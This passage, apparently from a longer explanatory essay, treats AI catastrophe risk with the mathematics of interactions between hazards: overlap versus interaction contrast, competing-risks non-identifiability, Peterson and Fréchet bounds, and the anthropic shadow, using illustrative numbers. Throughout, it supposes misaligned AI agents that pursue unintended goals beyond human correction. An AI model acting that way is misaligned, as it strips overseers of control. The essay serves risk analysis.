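# Identifying interaction terms in AI risk when no catastrophe has been observed

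## What is an interaction between routes to an AI catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe is civilisation-scale harm in which artificial intelligence plays a substantial causal part. None has happened. Researchers usually divide the risk into routes, which are causal paths by which AI could lead to catastrophe. In misalignment, AI systems act on goals their developers did not intend, and people lose the ability to correct them. In misuse, people use capable systems to do mass harm. AI could also help to start a war or make one harder to stop. Risk assessments mostly assess these routes separately, but how the routes interact determines whether the total risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks.

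Two hazards are enough to define an interaction precisely. A hazard is a dangerous condition that can occur without causing a catastrophe. In this example, hazard A is misaligned AI agents working on a large scale. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Hazard B is a major conflict, such as a war between great powers. The world could go through a decade of A, B, or both without a catastrophe.

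Some notation, with everything measured per decade:

- P(A) and P(B) are marginal probabilities. P(A) is the chance that A is present at some point in the decade, whatever happens with B.
- π is the joint probability, or overlap: the chance that A and B are both present in the same decade.
- P(A given B) is a conditional probability: the chance of A in those decades that contain B. It equals π divided by P(B).
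- r00, r10, r01 and r11 are response probabilities. They give the chance of an AI catastrophe in a decade with neither hazard, with A alone, with B alone, and with both.

The war itself does not count as the catastrophe, so r01 covers cases such as an automated launch system turning a limited war into a nuclear exchange without any misaligned agents.

### Dependence and the interaction contrast

People use the word "interaction" for two different facts about A and B.

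If the hazards were independent, the probability π that both occur would be P(A) × P(B). They are dependent when π is larger or smaller than that.

The interaction contrast concerns how much worse things are when they do coincide. On its own, A adds r10 − r00 to the chance of catastrophe, and B adds r01 − r00. Together they add r11 − r00. Subtract the two separate effects from the combined one and the result is

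r11 − r10 − r01 + r00.

The expression comes from epidemiology, where the hazards are exposures such as smoking. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) calls the interaction super-additive when the expression is positive and sub-additive when it is negative.

Two hazards can be dependent because they share a cause, even if neither influences the other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China to build the most capable AI would raise both the risk of war and the risk of losing control of AI. War would become more likely because automation shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and because AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count, so each side may misjudge the balance of power. Loss of control would become more likely because the racers would skimp on safety.

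A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much overlap a common cause can produce. Suppose the probability of a race is 0.5. Hazard A has probability 0.18 with a race and 0.02 without one, and hazard B has probability 0.36 with a race and 0.04 without one. Averaged over the two cases, P(A) is 0.10 and P(B) is 0.20, so if A and B were independent overall, both would occur with probability 0.02. If they are independent only within each case, the probability of both is the average of 0.18 × 0.36 and 0.02 × 0.04, which is about 0.033. That is about 60 percent higher, even though neither hazard affects the other.

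One hazard can also directly cause the other, which makes it easy to confuse dependence with the interaction contrast. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe several ways war could worsen loss of control over AI. Time pressure and scarcity may push armies to deploy systems before anyone has aligned them properly. That makes A more frequent when B is present, which is dependence. War may also lead governments to give those systems more information and authority, while inspectors lose access to the places where the systems run. A misaligned system is then more dangerous than the same system in peacetime, which affects r11 and therefore the contrast.

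Kempkey and colleagues write about civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers. The mechanisms plausibly carry over to larger wars, but that is an extrapolation from what they already consider the most speculative part of their argument. They also note that commanders may prefer slow, reliable systems because a failure in wartime does so much harm, which would weaken or reverse the dependence. They add that satellite imagery and AI-assisted monitoring may keep conflict zones visible, which would keep r11 low.

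Either property can exist without the other. A race might make both hazards more likely while each does its damage separately. The hazards would then be dependent, but the contrast would be zero because their joint harm would equal the sum of their separate harms. Or the two might coincide only by chance, but the contrast would still be positive if the war had cut the channels through which governments would have coordinated a shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related distinction for infrastructure. A shared weakness can make several services fail together, so a joint failure does not prove that one failure caused the next.

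### Total risk

Both quantities enter the total chance of catastrophe, T, and a short derivation shows how. Every decade falls into exactly one of four states:

- both hazards, with probability π
- A alone, with probability P(A) − π
- B alone, with probability P(B) − π
- neither, with probability 1 − P(A) − P(B) + π

Multiply each probability by the matching response probability and add:

T = π r11 + (P(A) − π) r10 + (P(B) − π) r01 + (1 − P(A) − P(B) + π) r00.

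Now collect the terms that contain π:

**T = r00 + P(A)(r10 − r00) + P(B)(r01 − r00) + π × (r11 − r10 − r01 + r00).**

An analyst who treats the hazards separately and adds the results gets the first three terms. The last term, the interaction term, is the overlap multiplied by the interaction contrast, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The formula holds for any two hazards A and B, whether or not they are independent.

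Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that the expected total of several losses equals the sum of the expected losses, even when the losses are strongly correlated. Simple addition fails when one disturbance changes the size of the loss from another, because the figures from scenarios where each disturbance occurs alone no longer apply.

A running example puts numbers in. Let P(A) = 0.10, P(B) = 0.20, r00 = 0, r10 = 0.02 and r01 = 0.01. These numbers are illustrative; they are nobody's estimate of the real risks. The separate terms come to 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.004, and so

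T = 0.004 + π(r11 − 0.03).

The remaining unknowns are the overlap π and r11, the chance of catastrophe in a situation that has never produced one. The overlap cannot exceed 0.10, because the probability of A is no higher than that. The table gives T for a few combinations of π and r11. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 0.02.

| r11 | T if π = 0 | T if π = 0.02 | T if π = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
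| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.0036 | 0.0030 |
| 0.03 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 0.10 | 0.0040 | 0.0054 | 0.0075 |
| 0.50 | 0.0040 | 0.0134 | 0.0275 |

In the row for r11 = 0.03, the contrast is zero, so how often the hazards occur together does not affect the risk. In the row for 0.50, the risk is more than three times what the separate terms give if the hazards are independent, and almost seven times if they overlap more. The first row is sub-additive, which could happen if, for example, a war destroyed data centres and left misaligned agents with little to run on.

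The same quantities answer a more practical question, which is how much more likely a catastrophe is in a decade with a major conflict than in one without. The difference splits into three parts:

- r01 − r00, the danger of conflict with no misaligned agents about
- (r10 − r00) × [P(A given B) − P(A given not B)], the danger from the additional misaligned agents that accompany conflict
- P(A given B) × the interaction contrast

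In the bottom right cell of the table, π = 0.05 and r11 = 0.50, so A has probability 0.25 in decades with conflict and 0.0625 in decades without. The three parts of the difference are 0.010, about 0.004 and about 0.118. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the third part, the contrast, and hardly any from the tendency of conflict and misaligned agents to arrive together. If r11 were 0.03, the contrast would be zero and the difference would shrink to about 0.014. On these numbers, an argument that war speeds up the deployment of unsafe AI supports only a modest increase in danger, unless a further argument shows that such AI adds more risk during a war than in peacetime.

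Reading any of this causally requires care. If governments slow the AI race and π falls, the identity gives the correct new T only with the new response probabilities, which may also have changed. If racing leads developers to cut back on safety testing, it probably raises r10 and r11 as well as the overlap. The race would then be what epidemiologists call a confounder. Decades with both hazards would also tend to be decades with a race, so part of what looks like a joint effect of A and B could be an effect of the race.

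### Additive and multiplicative scales

The contrast compares r11 with a sum, but an analyst could equally compare it with a product. On the multiplicative scale, the test is whether the two hazards together multiply the baseline risk r00 by the product of the factors by which each multiplies it alone. An interaction can be present on one scale and absent on the other. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with two small cases, set out below with their exposures relabelled as A and B.

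| | r00 | r10 | r01 | r11 | Additive contrast | Observed factor ÷ product of factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Second case | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.57 |

In the first case, A doubles the risk, B multiplies it by 2.5, and both together multiply it by 5, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale, but the contrast is 0.03. In the second case, the contrast is zero, but A and B together multiply the risk by 5, well below the 8.75 that multiplying their separate factors would give.

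With P(A) = 0.10 and P(B) = 0.20 as before, the identity gives T = 0.028 + 0.03π in the first case, so total risk rises with the overlap even though there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. In the second case, T = 0.031 whatever the value of π. In both cases, the additive scale correctly indicates whether the overlap affects the total chance of catastrophe. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) puts the criterion in terms of disease: two factors do not interact on the additive scale when the number of cases does not depend on how often they act together. It also proves that factors are always super-additive when each raises the risk and their effects multiply. For such factors, "no interaction" on the multiplicative scale therefore implies a positive additive contrast.

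The difference matters for decisions. In lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol reproduce, the risk was 0.0011 for people with neither exposure, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. The contrast is 0.0299, which is clearly positive, but the multiplicative measure is 0.78, which counts as a negative interaction. Suppose a city can clear asbestos from only some homes. If the differences in risk reflect the effect of asbestos, clearing it prevents about 36 cancers per thousand smokers and about 6 per thousand non-smokers, so the smokers' homes should come first. Going by the ratios would put non-smokers' homes first, because asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by more.

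The multiplicative scale is still useful, and VanderWeele and Knol advise checking both scales. They also point out that if each exposure has some effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales, so saying only that two risks "interact" conveys very little. The multiplicative scale can't be used in the running example because r00 is zero, and the risk ratios would require dividing by it.

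Statistical models that use an S-shaped curve to keep risk between zero and one can also mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki use such a curve to illustrate AI risk, and warn that a positive interaction coefficient inside it does not guarantee a positive interaction in the resulting score. The curve flattens as risk approaches one, which leaves less room for a second hazard to add risk. If the baseline risk is 0.5, each hazard alone raises it to 0.88, and the pair, with a positive coefficient, raises it to 0.99, then the contrast is 0.99 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.5, or −0.27. When the baseline risk is tiny, a coefficient of zero can instead produce a sizeable positive contrast.

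### An open problem for AI risk modellers

This mathematics is not new, but AI risk models rarely contain an interaction term. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which applies methods from nuclear and aerospace safety, observes that current assessments often analyse pathways to harm individually, and lists the modelling of correlated failures across AI systems among the most pressing gaps. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) include among their open questions how risk models can capture interdependencies when historical data are so limited. Kempkey and colleagues state that they leave out interactions between pathways, which makes their total too low where pathways reinforce each other and may lead them to count the same risk twice where pathways share a driver.

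Most current risk models instead assume independence, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper reports that this assumption "is rarely justified" and gives the example of a cyberattack with several steps. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of success at the two steps rise together. This dependence is within a single route, so a risk model could capture it exactly and still provide no information about r11 for two different routes.

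*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) rejects adding up individual failure probabilities and recommends copulas and Bayesian networks, among other methods. A copula is a function that joins marginal probabilities into a joint one, so in the running example it would supply π but not r11. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of conditional probabilities at each point. It can represent both π and r11, because the table for "catastrophe" would have r00, r10, r01 and r11 as its four entries, but someone would still have to supply a value for r11.

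The work also grows quickly with the number of risks. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs among five parameters and forty-five among ten. Hazards require even more work, because ten of them can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, each with its own response probability. Jackson and colleagues caution that modelling the dependencies explicitly can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them.

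## Why can a record without catastrophes not settle the interaction?

More data will settle an uncertain parameter only if the data are of the right kind. Statisticians distinguish estimation problems from identification problems. In an estimation problem, the analyst has too few observations, and more of the same kind would eventually pin the value down. In an identification problem, several values fit the observations equally well, and would still do so even with unlimited observations of the same kind. The interaction between routes to an AI catastrophe involves both problems. Further decades without a catastrophe would slowly reduce the estimation problem but would not help with the identification problem.

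### One equation, two unknowns

Suppose that n decades pass without a catastrophe, that each carries the same total chance of catastrophe T, and that the outcome of one decade has no bearing on the next. The probability of that clean record, which statisticians call its likelihood, is

**(1 − T)^n.**

The overlap π and the response probability r11 affect this expression only through T. In the running example, T = 0.004 + π(r11 − 0.03), so any two pairs of π and r11 that give the same T give the same likelihood, whatever n is.

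| π | r11 | Interaction contrast | T | Probability of 10 clean decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.904 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.904 |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.904 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.904 |

The likelihood, plotted over all values of π and r11, has a level ridge through these four points. The ridge extends to π = 0.006 and r11 = 1, where the two hazards rarely coincide but always cause catastrophe when they do.

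The points on the ridge describe very different worlds. With π = 0.10, misaligned agents work on a large scale only in decades with a major conflict, and about one in eleven decades with both hazards ends in catastrophe. With π = 0.02, the hazards coincide only as often as they would by chance, but one in three decades with both ends in catastrophe. A government at war while misaligned agents were already deployed would badly want to know which of these worlds it was in.

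Even an exact value of T would leave one equation with two unknowns. Prior beliefs can favour one part of the ridge, but a record without catastrophes never changes the relative odds of two points on it. To distinguish those points, researchers need a different kind of record, such as a count of the periods in which both hazards were present.

### How slowly a clean record limits T

A clean record does limit T itself, because a long one would be improbable if T were large. The conventional 95 percent limit is the value of T at which n clean decades would have a probability of only 5 percent. Setting (1 − T)^n equal to 0.05 gives

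**T = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),**

which is roughly 3/n once n is more than about ten.

In the running example, the worst case is π = 0.10 with r11 = 1, which gives T = 0.101. One clean decade gives an upper limit on T of 0.95, which is too high to exclude even the worst case. Counting every decade since AI research began in the 1950s gives seven clean decades and a limit of about 0.35. The limit falls below 0.101 only after 29 clean decades.

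Smaller interactions take far longer to exclude. Ruling out T = 0.01, the value along the ridge above, takes 299 decades without a catastrophe, or nearly three thousand years. Even if there were no interaction, so that the contrast was zero and T was 0.004, the world would have only a 30 percent chance of going that long without a catastrophe, so the evidence needed to exclude the interaction would probably never arrive.

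Software engineers faced the same problem when computers took over the control of aircraft and nuclear plants. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion could conclude from a period of testing without failures. If the failure rate is constant and the program has run for a time t0 without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t0/(t0 + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years.

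By the same rule, ten years without a catastrophe would justify even odds on ten more. An analyst can start with a firmer opinion, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that opinion and not on the record. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only a thousand. That tester essentially has to believe the system will last that long before testing starts.

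Testers can shorten the wait for a failure by running many copies of a system at once, but there is only one human civilisation to observe. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a first failure is more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with ten thousand.

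### Failures that coincide

Butler and Finelli also study a problem much closer to the interaction. To make software safer, engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. The system fails only if at least two versions go wrong on the same input. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in any hour is about one in a hundred million. Without assuming independence, the same failure rates allow any chance from zero to about one in a hundred.

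Butler and Finelli call the joint failure probabilities "interaction terms". They correspond to the overlap π in our notation, because they measure how often failures coincide. Butler and Finelli see no practical way to avoid measuring these probabilities directly, and they show how easily a test with no coincident failures can mislead. Suppose each version fails at a rate of one in 100,000 per hour, so that independence would imply about one coincident failure of a given pair in ten billion hours. Suppose the true rate of coincident failures is one in ten million per hour. A hundred years of testing would then have about a 92 percent chance of finding none. The testers might well conclude that the versions were independent, and they would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

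Experiments on less reliable programs suggest that this worry is realistic. In the best known of them, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain one way this can happen even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input was probably hard and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Input difficulty is a common cause of these failures, much as an AI race could be a common cause of misaligned agents and war. But Butler and Finelli warn against applying such results to very reliable systems. In their view, such experiments can refute a model of the dependence but cannot confirm one at very low failure rates.

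This is still an estimation problem, because the testers can watch every version separately and, with enough hours, could count the coincident failures. The first catastrophe, however, may prevent anyone from observing when the next would have come.

### Why more catastrophes would not reveal the dependence

Medical statisticians call this difficulty the problem of competing risks. A patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer, so the records contain the time and cause of death but not when cancer or another cause would have been fatal.

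We can treat misalignment and AI-driven conflict as competing risks in the same way. Let Y1 be the time at which misalignment would cause a catastrophe if it were the only possible cause, and Y2 the corresponding time for conflict. Observers see only the earlier of the two times and which risk caused the catastrophe. The two times are dependent if, for example, Y2 tends to come early in societies where Y1 does.

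David Cox pointed out the difficulty for two risks in 1959. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that a model with independent failure times can exactly reproduce any pattern of first failures and their causes, even if the underlying times are dependent. Complete records of first catastrophes from an unlimited number of comparable societies therefore could not, on their own, show whether the risks were dependent.

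1. At each time t, take the societies that have not yet had a catastrophe. Work out the rate at which they are now having one through misalignment, h1(t), and through conflict, h2(t). The records contain everything needed for this.
2. Build a new model with two clocks that have no influence on each other. The first goes off at rate h1(t) and the second at rate h2(t).
3. In the new model, the probability that neither clock has gone off by time t depends only on the sum of the two rates up to t. That sum is the total rate in the records, so the model gives the correct share of societies still unharmed at every t.
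4. Among those societies, the first clock goes off at rate h1(t) and the second at rate h2(t), as in the records. The model therefore reproduces the number, the timing and the causes of all the first catastrophes.

These steps work however Y1 and Y2 were originally related, so an independent model can always be made to fit the data. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence. Tsiatis warned that researchers often assumed independence and then took their model's good fit as support for the assumption. *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022) cites a proof by Wang that two dependent models can also generate the same observations, even if their degrees of dependence differ.

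The independent model goes wrong when someone asks what would happen if one cause disappeared. Tsiatis gives an example in which the probability that Y1 exceeds t1 and Y2 exceeds t2 is

exp(−0.1 t1 − 0.2 t2 − δ t1 t2),

where δ controls the dependence. With the second cause gone, the probability of surviving the first to age 8 (in arbitrary units) is exp(−0.8), or 45 percent. If δ is 0.02, an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 24 percent from perfect data. A government deciding whether to spend its effort on closing one route to catastrophe would face the same kind of error.

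A list of catastrophes with only their dates and causes would not be enough to identify even the dependence between Y1 and Y2, which is a different quantity from the interaction contrast. Records that also stated which hazards were present before each catastrophe would contain more information than Tsiatis's theorem assumes.

### Peterson's bounds

The records still exclude some possibilities. Suppose that over a century, 60 of 1,000 societies have a misalignment catastrophe first, 40 have a conflict catastrophe first, and 900 have neither. If the conflict route had been closed, between 60 and 100 societies would have had a misalignment catastrophe within the century. The 60 still would have had one, and so might anywhere from none to all of the 40 in which conflict came first. If the two risks were independent and their rates kept the same ratio throughout the century, the total would be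 about 61.

Arthur Peterson published the general version of this argument in 1976. For any time t,

**P(Y1 ≤ t and Y1 comes first) ≤ P(Y1 ≤ t) ≤ P(either comes by t).**

The gap between the two bounds is the probability that the other cause struck first by time t, so the bounds are tight only when the other cause is rare. *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) confirms that the bounds cannot be improved at any single t without further assumptions, as long as the times vary continuously. Considering a whole period allows slightly more to be ruled out. The share of societies where conflict struck first, but a misalignment catastrophe would otherwise have followed by time t, cannot fall as t grows, and some curves between Peterson's bounds break this rule.

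In practice the bounds are often too wide to help. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, tried them on 167 men in a prostate cancer study, of whom 113 had died of heart attacks and 54 of strokes or blood clots in the lung. They asked what share would have survived to 38 months if heart attacks had been the only danger. Peterson's bounds gave 35 to 54 percent. Slud and Rubinstein then limited the dependence by assuming that, at any given time, men whom the other causes had already struck would have had between half and twice the risk of a fatal heart attack that the rest had. That narrowed the range to 44 to 50 percent. The narrowing came entirely from the assumption, which the same data could not have tested.

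Knowing each risk separately is not enough to identify their interaction. Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2013), in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*, note that the joint distribution of Y1 and Y2 stays unidentified even if each variable's own distribution is fully known. They show that the analyst can often recover the joint distribution by assuming that the copula joining the two variables belongs to one of several standard families.

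### Can covariates restore identification?

Tsiatis's proof treats all the societies or patients as alike. Economists objected that it leaves out the information in covariates, the recorded characteristics, such as age or blood pressure, that real data usually include. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, established conditions under which the result fails once covariates are included.

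Heckman and Taber outline the argument in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*. In the main version, the covariates multiply the rate of each cause by a factor that can differ between causes. Very early on, hardly anyone has failed from either cause, so the dependence between the causes has not yet distorted the comparison between groups. The analyst can therefore infer the factors from early failure rates. The analyst then fixes a time and recovers the dependence by comparing survival across groups with every combination of the two factors. Finally, in groups where one factor is close to zero, that cause produces almost no failures, so the analyst can observe the other nearly alone.

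This works only if the covariates can move the rate of each cause to any value from zero upwards, whatever the rate of the other. For AI, that would require some groups of societies in which conflict was almost impossible while misalignment ranged from negligible to overwhelming, and others in which misalignment was almost impossible while conflict varied as widely. Heckman and Taber also warn that some identified models have no estimator that reliably approaches the true values as the data accumulate.

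More recent methods require less variation. *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions* (2023) was the first to identify the model from exclusion restrictions, assumptions that a covariate affects one cause but not the other. Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, shows that two yes-or-no covariates can be enough. Suppose some societies require safety tests that affect only the misalignment route, and some have a military hotline that affects only the conflict route. Let S00, S10, S01 and S11 be the shares without a catastrophe by some date in societies with neither measure, tests alone, a hotline alone, and both.

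Akhmedov assumes a copula from the Archimedean family, in which a single number θ sets the strength of the dependence. Each θ comes with a function φ that converts the survival probabilities so that the effects of the two causes simply add up. At the true θ,

φ(S11) − φ(S10) − φ(S01) + φ(S00) = 0.

This equation has the same form as the interaction contrast, but with transformed survival probabilities in place of the chances of catastrophe. If the family meets a further condition and both measures have some effect, only one θ satisfies the equation. If either effect is small, the data can be used to estimate θ only imprecisely.

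The exclusion restrictions are hard to believe for AI. If war hastens the deployment of unaligned AI, as Kempkey and colleagues suggest, a hotline that prevents wars also delays misalignment catastrophes, so the restriction fails. Akhmedov derives a test of the whole set of assumptions that can sometimes detect such a failure, but a rejection does not show which assumption is wrong.

The method is useless if no society has had a catastrophe, because all four survival shares then equal 1. Every φ in Akhmedov's model equals 0 at 1, so the equation holds for every θ and can't identify its value. Covariates can restore identification only after a number of catastrophes have happened across several groups.

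*Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) shows that the ratio of two covariates' effects on a risk can be identified without any assumption about how the risks depend on each other. With enough catastrophes to study, an analyst could therefore learn that one safety measure works twice as well as another against a given route to catastrophe, without learning anything about how that route depends on the others.

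### Does survival bias the record?

There is also a philosophical dispute about how much weight a record without catastrophes deserves. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies are therefore systematically too low for events that destroy observers.

Suppose a supervolcano erupts in one generation in ten, and nine eruptions in ten end all life. Only about 1.1 percent of the generations that life survives will have had an eruption, so survivors who count eruptions in the geological record will find about a ninth of the true frequency. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on past frequencies for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

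Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out the evidence from survival itself. With eruptions in one generation in ten, life would have less than one chance in ten thousand of lasting a hundred generations. With eruptions in 1.1 percent of generations, it would have a 37 percent chance. Surviving that long is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. According to Thomas, this effect cancels the bias, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

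To back this up, Thomas argues that a fishing example gives the anthropic shadow less support than it seems to. Someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with what lives in the pond, whereas the survival of life on Earth has a great deal to do with how often volcanoes erupt. Thomas also imagines a Martian who was never in danger and studies the Earth's history from a distance. No possible history is hidden from her, yet she has the same evidence about eruptions as the people on Earth and should reach the same estimate.

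Commenters on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about the paper, tested the argument with numbers. Trammell took two equally likely hypotheses, an annual extinction risk of one half and one of a tenth. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls from 0.50 to about 0.36. Trammell showed that two rival principles for reasoning about one's own existence both give this answer. Lukas Finnveden replied that the principles give slightly different answers, 0.385 and 0.357, if there are several inhabited planets. Finnveden also thought that something like a shadow might return if people compared themselves only with observers at the same stage of history, though neither commenter knew of anyone who had argued for that.

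Thomas has the stronger argument, since both principles still count survival as evidence of lower risk. But who is right hardly matters for identifying the interaction. If there is an anthropic shadow, decades without a catastrophe lower the estimate of T by less than the formula (1 − T)^n implies. If there is none, they lower it by the full amount. Either way, they do not favour one point on the ridge over another with the same T. Some AI catastrophes may also leave survivors who can record them, and the shadow does not arise for those.

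### Clean decades with weaker AI

All of these calculations assume that T stays the same across decades. Butler and Finelli make the equivalent assumption about software and note that testing is even harder without it, because the tester has to measure a separate failure rate for each point in time. Littlewood and Strigini likewise insist that past success is informative only about systems and conditions that closely resemble the old ones, and they add that nobody has a good measure of resemblance for software.

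AI systems have changed too quickly for that assumption to be plausible. Suppose today's risk is 0.101 per decade, the worst case in the running example, and the risk in each earlier decade was a tenth of that. Ruling out today's value would then take 296 decades without a catastrophe instead of 29.

A record without catastrophes constrains the interaction even less than it constrains the total chance of catastrophe. For most of the history of AI, no system could carry out long tasks with little supervision, so misaligned agents could not have been working on a large scale. In a decade from that period, P(A) and π are both zero, and the total chance of catastrophe reduces to r00 + P(B)(r01 − r00), which doesn't contain r11, the chance of catastrophe when misaligned agents and a major war are both present. Such a decade is therefore equally likely to pass without a catastrophe whether the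 two together would be harmless or would be certain to cause one.

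## How tightly do the separate probabilities bound the joint one?

We cannot estimate the overlap π from a record without catastrophes, but the separate probabilities of the two hazards limit it and are easier to estimate. Finance has the same problem with portfolios of losses. Rüschendorf, Vanduffel and Bernard point out in *Model Risk Management* that it is much easier to model and test each loss on its own than all of them jointly. Similarly, forecasters who would struggle to say how often misaligned agents and a major war will coincide may still be willing to estimate the probability of each.

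### Bounds for two events

Two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one happens, which gives an upper limit on the joint probability. The lower limit comes from the formula for the union, the event that at least one of them happens. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the cases with both events twice, so

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The left side is at most 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. It can't be negative either. Together:

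**max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).**

The union is smallest when the overlap is largest, and the other way round, so the same formula gives

**max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).**

These are the Fréchet bounds, or Boole–Fréchet bounds, and they cannot be tightened using P(A) and P(B) alone. Suppose a line of length 1 represents everything that could happen in a decade. Event A is a stretch of length P(A) starting at the left end, and event B is a stretch of length P(B). If B also starts at the left end, the shorter stretch lies inside the longer one, and the overlap equals the smaller probability. If B sits against the right end instead, the stretches overlap only if their lengths add up to more than 1, and then by the excess. Sliding B from one position to the other produces every overlap in between without changing P(A) or P(B), so every value in the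 range is possible.

George Boole gave the limits on the joint probability in 1854. He credited the lower one to Augustus De Morgan, who had used it to show that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both. Maurice Fréchet (1935) proved in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* that no tighter limits are possible when nothing is known about the dependence between the events. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) recount this history in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a guide for risk analysts they wrote for Sandia National Laboratories.

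The bounds extend to n events with probabilities p1, …, pn:

- all of them happen with a probability between max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) and the smallest p
- at least one happens with a probability between the largest p and min(1, p1 + … + pn)

The limits also work when each probability is known only as a range. The analyst calculates the lower limit from the low ends and the upper limit from the high ends. If P(A) is between 0.05 and 0.20 and P(B) is between 0.10 and 0.30, the probability that both events happen is between 0 and 0.20, and the probability that at least one happens is between 0.10 and 0.50.

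### Dependence cannot push the union above the sum

Suppose that in some period a misalignment catastrophe has probability 0.05 and a conflict catastrophe has probability 0.03. The chance of both is then between 0 and 0.03, and the chance of at least one is between 0.05 and 0.08.

| Relation between the catastrophes | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 | 0.08 |
| They are independent | 0.0015 | 0.0785 |
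| The conflict catastrophe happens only alongside the other | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Adding two separate risks doesn't understate the chance of at least one catastrophe, even if the risks are correlated. The sum is the highest chance that the two probabilities allow under any form of dependence. Positive correlation lowers the chance because it puts more of the catastrophes in the same periods and leaves more periods with none.

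This looks like a contradiction of the running example, where the separate terms add up to 0.004 but T can be many times larger. The difference is that A and B in that example are hazards, not catastrophes, and the separate terms use r10 and r01, the chances of catastrophe when the other hazard is absent. Take π = 0.05 and r11 = 0.50, which gives T = 0.0275. In that world:

- catastrophes with misaligned agents present have probability 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.026
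- catastrophes with a major conflict present have probability 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0265

These add up to 0.0525, which is above T, as the union bound requires. The sum counts the catastrophes with both hazards twice.

Suppose an analyst asks two experts for these figures. The expert on misalignment assumes a world at peace and answers 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002. The expert on conflict assumes a world without misaligned agents and answers 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002. The analyst adds the answers and gets 0.004, about a seventh of the true risk. The addition is sound, but neither answer is the marginal probability the analyst needed, which averages over decades with and without the other hazard. Published estimates of the risk from a single route seldom make clear whether they average over other hazards or assume them absent, and it would help a good deal if forecasters said which they had done.

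A high r11 can therefore make the total exceed the sum of the separate estimates only if each estimate leaves out the other hazard. If the estimates include it, their sum already overstates the total.

Severity is another way for the danger to exceed the sum, even when the marginals are correct. Suppose either catastrophe alone does one unit of damage, but the two together do ten, because each destroys the means of recovering from the other. With the probabilities above, the expected damage is

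0.05 + 0.03 + 8 × P(both),

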